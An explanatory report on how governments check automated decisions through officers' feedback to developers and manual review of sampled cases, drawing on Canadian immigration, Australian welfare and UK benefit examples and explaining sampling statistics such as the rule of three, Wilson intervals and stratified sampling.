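# Staff Feedback to Developers and Manual Sample Review as Quality Controls on Automated Government Decisions

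## What the two controls are and which errors they are meant to catch

Government agencies use software to decide, or help officials decide, who gets a visa, a benefit or a tax refund. An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes all or part of an administrative decision about a person, or prepares part of one. An administrative decision is one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Many agencies that run ADM systems depend on two quality controls. Officials who handle cases report problems to the software's developers, and staff manually review a sample of its decisions.

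### What an ADM system is

Official definitions of automated decision-making are broad. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including systems that only recommend a decision to an official, summarise a file, or supply facts from another database. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes full automation, in which the system decides about a client on its own, from partial automation, in which it contributes a score, a recommendation, or one of a series of determinations to a decision that an officer makes.

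Canada and Australia treat simple software differently. The Canadian directive excludes programs that only perform a calculation or apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Australia's national information and privacy regulator, the OAIC, counts benefit and tax calculators as a basic form of ADM in its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. The wider Australian definition is more useful for quality control, since a calculator that uses last year's rate will underpay everyone whose payment it calculates.

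Systems also differ in where their rules come from. In a rules-based system, staff read the law and write out its conditions, such as that an applicant must have lived here for 12 months and earn less than the limit to be paid. Anyone who can read the rules can trace a result back to the line that produced it. In a machine-learning system, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and the software fits a statistical model to predict the outcome of new cases, usually as a score. Staff then choose the score that triggers an action. If having two addresses in one year raises an applicant's score, that pattern came from the old cases, not from a rule someone wrote. Any mistakes officers made in those cases also carry over into the model. Developers can fix a written rule by editing it, but a faulty model may need new data and retraining.

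### One claim, from application to notice

In an invented example, tenants can claim a monthly rent supplement if they have lived in a region for a year and earn less than $2,000 a month on average. Ana, who drives a delivery van for $1,600 a month, applies through an online form. The system fetches her pay records from the tax authority and her address from a population register. One written rule tests how long she has lived in the region, and another averages the pay she received over the last three months. A learned model then scores the chance that the claim contains a false statement. If Ana passes both rules and has a low score, the system grants the supplement without anyone looking at the file. If she fails a rule, the system refuses the claim. If her score is high, the system sends the claim to an officer. In every case, the software writes the notice telling her the result.

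The developer writes, trains or maintains the system, and may be agency staff, another department or a contractor. The developer did most of this work before Ana applied and will probably never see her file. The front-line officer handles individual cases using the system's outputs, which includes opening the high-scoring claims and, in many agencies, answering the phone when someone disputes a letter. The reviewer sees Ana's claim later, perhaps weeks after the notice went out, and only if it is in the batch the agency selected.

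Suppose Ana's employer paid her January wages late, in February. She then received four payments from February to April, totaling $6,400. The system divides this total by three, calculates her income as $2,133 a month, and refuses her, though she has never earned more than $1,600 a month.

### The two controls

A staff feedback loop carries officers' observations to developers, who either change the system or refuse with reasons, and tell the officers what they decided. In Ana's case, the officer who takes her call looks at the payslips, grants the supplement and records an override, which is a departure from the system's result. The override corrects her claim but leaves the averaging rule unchanged. The loop begins when the officer's explanation, that January's wages arrived in February, reaches the developer. The developer may change the rule to count income in the month Ana earned it,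 or may reply that the statute counts income on the day of receipt and that only a change in the law would help. Either response completes the loop, but it stays incomplete if nobody answers the officer's report.

In sample review, staff examine a selection of automated decisions by hand. The agency may pick cases at random or favour those it considers risky, and it can review them in two ways. In a blind re-decision, an officer decides the case afresh without seeing the system's result, and the agency compares the two outcomes. In a checklist review, the reviewer sees the result and checks it against set questions. A checklist is quicker, but it exposes the reviewer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who sees $2,133 on the screen will tick yes when asked whether Ana's average income exceeds the limit. An officer who decides blind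 from her payslips will get $1,600. But an officer who decides blind from the same tax records as the system, and averages them in the same way, will reproduce the error, so the records the officer uses matter as much as hiding the system's result.

*What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, the NSW Ombudsman's advice to agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, recommends both controls. It advises agencies to systematically review errors that users have collected, and to regularly hold back a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system.

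In machine learning research, "feedback loop" also refers to a model whose outputs shape the data it later learns from. Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, gives the example of police who repeatedly return to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate there. A staff feedback loop is a channel between people and doesn't involve this mechanism. The two can overlap, however, if developers retrain a model on decisions that officers made with its score in front of them, because some of what looks like the officers' judgement will then reflect the earlier score.

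### Safeguards that do a different job

Some agencies have an officer approve every decision before it takes effect. This doesn't produce an error rate, and developers learn nothing from it unless somebody collects what the officers noticed. Approval can also become a formality. The NSW Ombudsman lists what an officer may need for the involvement to be genuine, including enough time, access to the source information, and the practical ability to reject the output. It also warns of "technology complacency", in which control gradually passes to the system.

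Testing before launch uses cases that the project team chose, under the law as it stood at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends scenarios with known outcomes and wants the officials who own the policy to lead the tests. But a team that never thought of late wages will not write a scenario about them. A pilot on real cases is better at catching such omissions, provided that the agency then launches the process it piloted. In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted the use of Home Office travel records to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. Staff first checked payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the families. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC dropped this upfront check for the 2025 rollout, largely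 because it had to rely on temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. It also extended the data matching from the past 12 months to the past five years, so the pilot's good results came from a different process than the one HMRC launched.

Unlike these two controls, an appeal has to be started by the claimant, who must recognise that something is wrong and have the time and confidence to dispute it. A person who received money in error has little reason to appeal. An appeal also settles one case, and its result may never reach a developer. Some statutes separately allow an agency to replace a decision that its system made, so it can correct errors that a reviewer or an officer has found. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who instruct Australia's legislative drafters, raises one of the questions this power leaves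 open about appeals, which is whether the claimant can seek merits review of the replacement, meaning a fresh decision on the facts and the law.

### Kinds of error

Some errors begin when the system misreads data, which may be accurate for the purpose it was collected for but misleading for another. HMRC's travel records showed that passengers intended to fly but did not prove that they left. The records also missed the return of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland over the land border, so a family back from holiday looked like one that had emigrated. HMRC staff responded to a match by opening an enquiry, suspending the payments at once and asking the family for evidence that it lived in the UK, so the matching alone did not end anyone's benefit.

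Other errors enter when someone translates the law into code. For example, the rent supplement might require tenants to have lived in the region for any 12 of the past 24 months, but the developer might code this as the most recent 12 months. The program would then refuse eligible tenants who were away last summer, even though it runs as the developer intended.

A rule can also match its written source and still miss circumstances that the law makes relevant. Suppose a claimant must make reasonable efforts to attend appointments, and the agency decides that two absences show a lack of effort. The software counts the absences correctly but has no field for the week the claimant spent in hospital. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), an earlier edition of the drafting guidance, lists whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" as an example of evaluative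 judgement, and says that automation is riskier when a decision needs more human thought. A developer cannot fix this fault alone, because the remedy is usually to send such cases to a person, and that is a decision about policy and staffing.

Drift is a change in applicants, data or law that makes a once accurate system less accurate. A fraud model trained when most claimants had fixed salaries may give high scores to honest people with irregular earnings once delivery work becomes common. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes drift caused by a change in law. Australian job seekers on income support must complete tasks such as attending interviews. Until April 2022, the statute required the government to reduce or cancel the payments of those who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must"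 to "may", so an official had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. Nobody updated the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically once an official recorded a failure without an excuse, and 964 people lost their income support before the responsible department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals describe the result of an error, whatever its cause. A wrongful grant gives someone a benefit or visa to which the law does not entitle them, and a wrongful refusal withholds one that is due. If the rent supplement system counted too few of Ana's payments, it would pay people who earn too much. Agencies often have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. HMRC estimated that fraud and error led to £270 million in Child Benefit overpayments in 2024-25, and the travel data did find people who were no longer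 eligible. But the National Audit Office estimated that only 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the first rollout were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% concerned people who proved eligible or whom payroll checks removed. For a family that depends on the money, a mistaken suspension is in effect a temporary wrongful refusal.

A notice can be defective even when the outcome is right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects a statement of reasons to give the findings of fact, explain why the agency preferred this decision, and list the ways to challenge it. A printout of the outcome is not enough. Ana's letter might read only "your income exceeds the limit". Without the months and amounts, she cannot see that the system counted four payments. A reviewer who checks only outcomes will not mark the letter as faulty.

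Any of these errors may be systematic or isolated. A systematic error recurs in every case with the same features because a rule, model or data source is defective. An isolated error happens once, as when a clerk types the wrong date of birth. An officer who misunderstands a rule gets one caseload wrong, but software with the same mistake built in applies it to every claim in the country, which is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to plan for large-scale correction before they switch a system on. But once staff know which features trigger a systematic error, they can search for everyone affected and stop the error with one repair. A systematic error can still be rare. Late January wages might affect one claim in 500, and a modest random sample could easily contain none of those claims.

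### Why an agency might want both

Reviewers can estimate how often errors occur by checking a random sample. If they open 400 automated decisions and find 12 wrong, the estimated error rate is about 3%, with a margin of error. The agency cannot estimate the rate from officers' reports, because officers see only the claims the system sends them and the people who complain, and they write reports when they have time. Ten reports about late wages could reflect ten wrong refusals or ten thousand.

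An officer can often explain an error that a reviewer finds. The reviewer records that the system's figure was $2,133 and the payslips show $1,600, while the officer has spoken to Ana and knows about the late payment. An agency with both controls could use that explanation to pull a separate sample of claims with two payments in one month and find out how many people the rule has harmed. It could also ask officers about a cluster of refusals that reviewers could not explain. The NSW Ombudsman recommends both practices but offers no evidence that one makes up for the gaps in the other. So far, the case for using them together is an inference from what each control records.

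That argument holds only if somebody on the staff can recognise the error. In the Australian cancellations, Services Australia, which pays income support, had a quality-checking system meant partly to find decisions that the legislation did not support. Staff at both the agency and the department in charge of the policy believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the checks would probably not have caught them. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising the department on something else.

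## How agencies say they run the two controls

Laws, official guidance and agencies' own documents show what governments require or promise, how an agency designed a control and what the plan leaves open. They can't show whether the control catches errors. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has published many such documents. In *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, IRCC officials say the department has published more algorithmic impact assessments than any other federal body. An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that a Canadian department completes before it launches an ADM system. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four impact levels, and that level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

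### From rule to approval at IRCC

An applicant for a Canadian visa or permit must be eligible, meaning they meet the conditions of the program, and admissible, which depends on matters such as security and criminal history. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that approve all or part of an application. Seven approve one part, usually eligibility, and an officer decides the rest. The other two can grant final approval automatically in some cases, one for electronic travel authorizations and the other for emergency travel from Ukraine. None of the tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

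Officers wrote all the rules in five of the nine tools. The other four handle visitor visas, visitor records (for people already in Canada) and applications from spouses and partners. They combine officers' rules with rules that machine-learning software derived from past files. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the software can scan many earlier applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. The patterns it finds become if-then rules that reviewers can read and that stay the same until IRCC changes them.

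Four groups examine a rule before it is used. Lawyers compare it with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the legislation, and policy staff check it against the government's standards for automated decisions. Migration officers judge whether it is relevant to the program's requirements, and data analysts check that it groups applications consistently. Officers can therefore object to a bad rule before it affects anyone, but only if they foresee the problem. Problems are harder to foresee with a learned rule, which predicts what officers used to approve, including any mistaken approvals.

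Once the tool is running, it sends complex applications to an officer for full manual review and approves eligibility for routine ones. For routine applications, an officer then checks admissibility, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

These tools can only approve applications, so their direct errors are wrongful approvals. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covers two tools for people applying for work permits from inside Canada, concludes from this that the tools cause no negative impacts themselves. But they can still make refusals more likely if officers become suspicious of applications that a tool didn't approve. IRCC evidently recognizes this risk, since it teaches officers that an application is not a candidate for refusal just because a tool didn't approve it.

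### The sample of automatic approvals

IRCC has used such tools since 2018, starting with visitor visa applications from China and India. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes the check on them in one sentence. IRCC redirects "a certain percentage" of the applications that the system has selected for automatic approval of eligibility, and staff review these in full. The department calls this a "feedback loop", but it is a form of sample review.

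Suppose, in an invented example, that the tool marks 1,000 visa applications as routine and IRCC redirects 50 of them to officers, who assess them in full and find two applicants ineligible. IRCC then has reason to think that some of the other 950 should not have passed either, and it can start looking for the faulty rule in those two files. Since officers assess the redirected files before IRCC issues visas, the department can also avoid two wrong approvals. The applicants in the sample presumably wait longer. IRCC says that the system allows eligibility assessments of simple files to go 87% faster, and files sent for full manual review lose that time saving.

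For the in-Canada work permits, IRCC monitors whether officers reach the same positive findings on eligibility as the tools. The department claims that this "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". The comparison could reveal that a tool approved applicants whom officers would have questioned. But officers wrote the tools' rules, so any mistaken view they hold about a group of applicants may affect both sets of findings, and the agreement rate would be high despite the bias.

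IRCC also can't tell from a sample of automatic approvals alone whether officers have become harsher with the applicants whose files the tool sent to them, because the sample contains none of those files. To find out, it would need a different comparison, such as refusal rates for similar applications before and after launch, or decisions by officers who don't know how the tool sorted the file.

### Officers' reports after launch

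IRCC has published less about how officers report problems. According to IRCC's *Using technology responsibly*, a team that includes processing officers takes part throughout the development and use of the tools. In yes-or-no answers in the impact assessment for in-Canada work permits, IRCC says that it has a mechanism to capture feedback from users, that officers can override the system, and that it logs the overrides. It doesn't say what the feedback mechanism is, who reads the reports, or whether officers get a reply.

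The questionnaire gives no extra points for a better feedback mechanism. IRCC earned one of its 35 points for reducing risk by having any way to capture users' feedback, and one more for the override log. It also received four risk points because the system's users work in a different part of the organisation from its developers. That separation is a good reason to have a staff feedback loop, since a developer in another branch is unlikely to hear officers discuss a strange file.

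IRCC also says on the form that it logs every change to the model and records which version of the system supported each decision. If an officer correctly reported a faulty rule, staff could use those records to find the date it went live and list the applications it affected. An override log alone would show only the cases in which an officer noticed the fault.

### The peer review of the work-permit model

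IRCC launched another tool on 7 November 2023 for International Experience Canada, a program that gives work permits to young people from participating countries. Staff based the tool's rules on the criteria officers already applied and did not use machine learning. The tool approves eligibility in routine cases, while officers still assess admissibility and make every final decision.

Canada's rules require an outside expert to review a system at this level of impact before launch, and the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed this one. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises the findings and gives the department's reply. The reviewers worked from documents that IRCC supplied, including the impact assessment, the logic of the rules and the proposed quality assurance plan. They had no significant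 concerns about the model's use and called it "highly accurate and interpretable", although the summary gives no accuracy figure. They did criticise the arrangements for monitoring and training.

The reviewers' first criticism was that IRCC had not described its monitoring clearly enough. They wanted it to name the position or team responsible for auditing the model and responding to concerns about it. IRCC replied with a revised plan, under which it would select a random sample of applications twice a week for processing staff to assess fully by hand. Its Advanced Analytics Solutions Centre would produce quality statistics every week. After three months, it could switch to every two weeks or every month if the main measures met expectations. If the statistics showed irregularities that might indicate abuse of the program, IRCC would carry out a targeted review, and its Integrity Risk Management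 Branch would propose measures to the program's owners.

This is IRCC's most specific account, and it answers much of the criticism. IRCC says how often staff take the sample and who writes the report. But the trigger for a targeted review is possible abuse of the program, which is a different problem from a rule that misclassifies honest people. The reply doesn't name anyone to whom an officer could report such a rule. The centre that reports on the tool's quality also wrote the user manual and ran the training, so it has a stake in the result.

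The second criticism concerned automation bias. Officers who knew that the model had approved an applicant's eligibility might be less strict when they checked admissibility and made the final decision. IRCC replied that the random sample would guard against this, and that it had left the model's rules out of the user manual for the same reason. IRCC cited no test of whether leaving them out helps. Officers who don't know the rules can't defer to a particular one, but leaving out the rules doesn't stop officers from knowing the result, which was the reviewers' concern.

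Leaving out the rules also makes officers' reports less useful. The NSW Ombudsman says a person making a decision may need to understand how the system works and be able to request changes to it. Suppose the model wrongly treats a gap between two passports as a gap in an applicant's history. An officer who has read the rules could point to the line responsible, while one who hasn't could only report that several files with new passports looked odd, leaving someone else to find the cause.

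IRCC collected officers' views on the tool before launch. A small number of nominated staff tried it in user acceptance testing, in which future users work with a finished system to see whether it suits the job. They handled the model's output, practised the quality checks and identified problems. The rest of the team received a recorded virtual training session. The testers' comments could reach the developers in time to change the model, but this testing ends when the tool goes live and the whole team begins to see real applications.

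### What IRCC has published about results

IRCC's descriptions of its tools don't give the percentage of approvals it redirects, the number of files its officers have reviewed, or how often they agreed with a tool. IRCC has published the gain in speed for visitor visas but no matching figure for accuracy. The weekly statistics for International Experience Canada don't appear in these documents either, so an outsider can't tell whether the sample has ever led IRCC to change a rule.

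IRCC's first AI strategy, reported on 24 February in *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026), does not give a sampling share or an agreement rate either. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, this automation has assessed more than seven million applications. Reviewing even one in a thousand would have given the department about 7,000 comparisons between a tool and an officer. In the strategy, IRCC promises to run regular audits and tests, refine its systems in response to feedback, and share the results of its experiments with AI tools. It also promises a governance framework that "will define roles and responsibilities" over the life of a system, which is close to what the peer reviewers had asked for on one model more than two years earlier.

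IRCC keeps the rules internal because applicants who knew them could tailor their forms to pass. Publishing an overall agreement rate would not carry the same risk, since knowing that officers agreed with a tool in, say, 98% of sampled cases would not help anyone write a fraudulent application.

### What official rules require

Canada's federal departments are bound by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes a senior official responsible for each system, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program. Under the 2023 version, that official must develop processes to monitor the system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis". That version does not require sampling, a minimum number of files or blind review. A department could comply by having officers re-decide cases every week or by checking a dashboard of approval rates once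 a year. The official must also publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets program objectives, but the requirement does not mention error rates.

The 2023 text has no explicit duty to collect officers' observations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, proposed a similar duty. Departments would have to document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and officers' overrides, and use them to identify problems and take corrective action. Overrides would then provide evidence about the system as well as correct single cases. But the proposal would not require anyone to tell the officer what happened next, and it could miss patterns of errors that an officer notices in cases someone else decides.

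The draft is evidence of what the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted, but the final wording may differ. The Secretariat planned to publish the revised Directive in late spring 2025, according to its consultation page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The peer review requirement is subsection 6.3.5 in the 2023 text and 6.3.6 in the draft, but the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* cites it as 6.3.7, so the Secretariat appears to have made further changes after the draft.

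The peer review guide also requires a department to respond to its reviewers by specifying what it will change or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. A staff feedback loop needs the same kind of response to be complete. The draft does not require departments to respond to officers this way, even though officers work with the system every day and the outside reviewers read the documents only once, before launch.

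Australian guidance is more specific about method but has less force, because it is only advice. The NSW Ombudsman advises agencies to hold back a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. This describes a blind re-decision more clearly than anything in the Canadian texts. When agencies review the errors that users have collected, the Ombudsman wants them to include both false positives and false negatives. In a benefits system, these are wrongful grants, which claimants seldom report, and wrongful refusals. The guidance also advises agencies to use staff feedback as a source for their regular audits.

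The Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise describes the checklist in its March 2025 guide as non-mandatory. Its advice is mainly about responsibility. Agencies should decide early who will monitor the system and who will act on the findings, and agree on the data sources and a reporting schedule. They should retest the system each time they modify it. The guide also recommends an audit trail that records each decision point and that users can't alter. Reviewers who sample decisions need this trail to find the step at which a decision went wrong.

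### A schedule in which human review shrinks

IRCC plans to issue its statistics less often after three good months. Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation services, has published a schedule for how much to check a system once it has performed well. Its Meetings tool transcribes conversations between officers and the people they supervise and turns them into structured notes. The tool doesn't decide anything, but a note that wrongly records drug use could affect someone's liberty. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) sets out the schedule in four phases.

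| Phase | Officers testing the tool | What human reviewers read | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Everything, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5, working independently | Everything, alongside automated evaluation | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10%, including everything flagged as a problem | 200 meetings |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A statistical sample, while automated evaluation covers everything | None |

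Although the share of meetings reviewed falls from 100% to 10%, reviewers at the weekly limits read as many meetings in the third phase as in the first: 20 a week, compared with 50 in the second. The number of meetings that nobody at Recidiviz reads rises from none to 180 a week. The 10% isn't a purely random selection, since it includes every output that the automated evaluation or anyone else has flagged. That is a sensible way to find errors, but a reviewer who found mistakes in half of those 20 meetings could not conclude that half of all 200 had mistakes.

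Recidiviz used its human reviewers' judgements to develop a second AI system, which does the automated evaluation. This system applies the same kind of criteria to far more notes than people could read. It may miss problems that the reviewers' judgements did not cover, so after full release Recidiviz still has people read all the notes it marks as faulty and a sample of those it rates as good.

Recidiviz moves to the next phase only if the rates of serious and moderate errors are below set thresholds, which become stricter as the tool spreads. After a sustained rise in errors, it returns the tool to the previous phase. These rules are firmer than a plan to check less often if all goes well, though Inagaki doesn't give the thresholds or any error rates. Officers give structured feedback in the first two phases but only "ad hoc" feedback in the last, when the most people are using the tool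 and could report a rare problem. This account comes from Recidiviz, the tool's developer, whose own staff do the reviewing.

### The choices left to an agency

An agency setting up these controls first has to decide who will do the review. IRCC uses processing staff, who know the program and can judge a file as their colleagues would. They may also share their colleagues' mistakes, as in the Australian job-seeker cancellations, where staff throughout two agencies misunderstood the law. Developers know where a tool tends to fail but have a reason to want a favorable result. The NSW Ombudsman suggests that independent experts carry out routine audits, and that the lawyers who check whether the code reflects the law correctly should preferably not have helped design it. An agency could combine these approaches by having officers re-decide the weekly sample and an outside lawyer read the rules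 once a year.

An agency that plans to review a sample of cases must also choose which cases to draw from and when to draw them. If it takes a case before the system decides, the system's result can't sway the reviewer, and a system error can't harm that applicant. If it takes the case after the decision, it can check the notice as well as the outcome, but anyone wrongly refused has already received the letter. Sampling at random from all cases shows how the whole system performs, while sampling from flagged cases finds more errors per hour of work.

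Blind review takes some preparation because officers normally see the system's result. For in-Canada work permits, IRCC gives processing officers a spreadsheet that shows how the tool sorted each application. It presents the result neutrally and tells officers that the groups don't indicate risk. IRCC is more restrictive with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which finds patterns in confirmed fraud cases so that staff can pick out new applications for further verification. According to the 2026 briefing note, IRCC doesn't share that tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide individual applications. It could similarly remove the system's result from the files it gives reviewers for its quality sample, but it doesn't state in its public descriptions whether it does.

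An officer's report will have no effect unless someone has a duty to answer it. In many systems the developer can't do this alone, because some reports, like the one about Ana's late wages, depend on what the law requires, and only the people responsible for the policy can settle that. The NSW Ombudsman wants agencies to track the progress of changes that an audit recommends. An agency could track officers' reports in the same way, with a named owner and a date for each reply, so that it at least knows how many are unanswered.

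Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. Canada's 2023 Directive covers approval to start one. A system at the third impact level needs the approval of the deputy head, who runs the department, and one at the fourth needs that of the Treasury Board. The two lower levels need no special approval, and IRCC's in-Canada work-permit tools are at the second. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, stopping a system might involve staff placing an alert in it when a rule may be out of date, turning off the affected part, and giving officers instructions for working around the fault. Trained officers must then be available to decide those cases by hand, which is harder for an agency that has cut staff because the software was doing the work. Recidiviz has decided in advance to move its tool back a phase if there is a sustained rise in errors. According to the published reply on International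 Experience Canada, IRCC's integrity branch can propose measures to the program's owners, but the reply gives no error rate at which the owners would have to suspend automatic approvals.

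## What a sample can and cannot detect

IRCC says it redirects "a certain percentage" of its automatic approvals to officers. In a large caseload, the percentage matters much less than the number of files reviewed. Reviewers who open 300 random files learn about as much from a system that decided 100,000 cases as from one that decided ten million. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that in a random sample, chance picks the files and every case has a known probability of selection. Reviewers who take the files at the top of the pile do not have a random sample.

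### The chance of including an error

If a system decides a share p of its cases wrongly, a case picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p. A sample of n such cases is entirely correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it includes at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. An error that affects 0.1% of decisions requires a sample about 20 times as large for the same chance.

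| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the caseload is much larger than the sample. In a small caseload, each correct file a reviewer sets aside raises the error rate among the rest. GAO publishes tables for small caseloads. With 500 cases and five errors, a reviewer needs 225 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 299 in the table above.

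National benefit systems are too large for this to help, but reviewing a tiny percentage of claims can still reveal a lot. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviewed 13,043 claims for its latest estimates of fraud and error, or about 0.05% of the claims in payment, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). For the State Pension it reviewed only 0.01% of claimants, but a sample of that size, 1,496 people, has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of an error that affects one claim in 500.

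### Estimating the error rate

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the system makes none. If n files are all clean, the highest error rate p that is still plausible is about 3/n, the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is known as the rule of three. An agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% after 300 clean files, but only that it is below about 10% after 30. At the US veterans' agency, staff reviewed 3 of 183 automated claims, and about 27% of a separate sample was wrong. At that error rate, there is roughly a 39% chance that three reviewed claims would all be clean.

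When reviewers find errors, they need a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of files reviewed. For 12 errors in 400 files, this gives 3% plus or minus 1.7 points, or 1.3% to 4.7%. If the agency drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many files.

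The textbook formula fails when errors are few, as they usually are in a working system. For one error in 50 files, it gives a range of −1.9% to 5.9%. With no errors, the estimated variation is zero, as the National Academies point out in a discussion of financial audits, so the interval is the single point 0%. Researchers who test language models on small sets of questions have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval was one of the two best methods for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval contains every true rate at which the observed count would be unsurprising. It runs from 0.4% to 10.5% for one error in 50 files, and from 1.7% to 5.2% for 12 in 400.

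An agency can also decide in advance how many errors in a sample will stop a batch of decisions, which auditors call acceptance sampling. In GAO's example, reviewers check 180 of 2,500 records and accept the batch if they find six errors or fewer. This carries about a 5% risk of rejecting a batch with an error rate of 1.75%, and a 10% risk of accepting one with a rate of 5.8%. GAO warns that the method assumes a long series of batches from the same steady process. Weekly batches from one version of a program fit this assumption better than a single audit of several offices.

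### Small groups and stratified sampling

A low overall error rate can hide a very high one in a small group. If 1% of claimants for the rent supplement have irregular wages, and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong but everyone else's right, its overall error rate is 0.2%, or one case in 500. A random sample of 300 would contain about three people from the group and have only a 45% chance of including a wrong decision. If it did include one, a reviewer could easily dismiss it as an isolated error in a system that is 99.8% accurate.

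In stratified sampling, the agency divides its cases into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If it samples claimants with irregular wages separately, it needs only 14 of their cases for a 95% chance of including one with the error, compared with 1,497 cases from the whole caseload. This only works if somebody knows which group to separate, and officers' reports can help identify it.

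The agency must then reweight the results. Suppose it reviews 150 claimants with irregular wages and finds 30 errors (20%), then reviews 150 other claimants and finds none. Adding the two groups together gives 30 errors in 300 cases, or 10%. But claimants with irregular wages make up only 1% of the caseload, so the correct estimate is 1% of 20% plus 99% of 0%, which is 0.2%. Each sampled case is weighted by the number of cases in its stratum divided by the number sampled from it.

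American unemployment insurance uses this method for refusals. States sample 150 of each of three kinds of denial, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Monetary denials concern the claimant's past earnings, separation denials concern how the last job ended, and nonseparation denials concern other conditions, such as being available for work. A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives these figures for an imaginary state:

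| Kind of denial | All denials | Cases reviewed | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 24,260 | 127 | 12.01% |
| Separation | 29,674 | 129 | 0.76% |
| Nonseparation | 63,255 | 131 | 11.06% |

Treating the 387 reviewed cases as one pool gives an error rate of about 7.9%. Weighting each kind of denial by its share of all denials gives about 8.6%, or roughly 10,100 people. The pooled figure is too low because nonseparation denials are more than half of all denials but only a third of the sample.

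### Random and targeted selection

Targeted selection works better than random selection when the agency wants to find and correct errors and has good reason to suspect certain cases. GAO notes that if 5% of records are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five errors, while auditors who know which records are prone to error can find many more with the same effort. Since 2022, DWP has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent claims for advances of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

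DWP could make that comparison only because it also had a random control group. It found that the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals for review. Without random cases, an agency can't tell whether it finds more errors in a group because the group has more or because reviewers look there more often. It also can't find errors that nobody suspects, which is one reason tax authorities conduct random audits alongside targeted ones.

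A random sample is a poor way to catch errors. If an agency reviews 5% of its decisions at random, it will on average see 5% of the errors and miss the rest. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine random and targeted selection to limit the share of errors that escape review. Each decision has a confidence score, either from the system itself or from a separate checker. A person reviews every decision whose score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of those above it.

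If that random share is 5%, each error found in it counts as 20, because on average another 19 like it went unreviewed. Each such error raises the threshold, so people review more cases. An error in a case scored below the threshold, which people would have caught anyway, lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of errors that go uncaught settles near the agency's target even if the confidence scores are bad, though people then have to review more cases.

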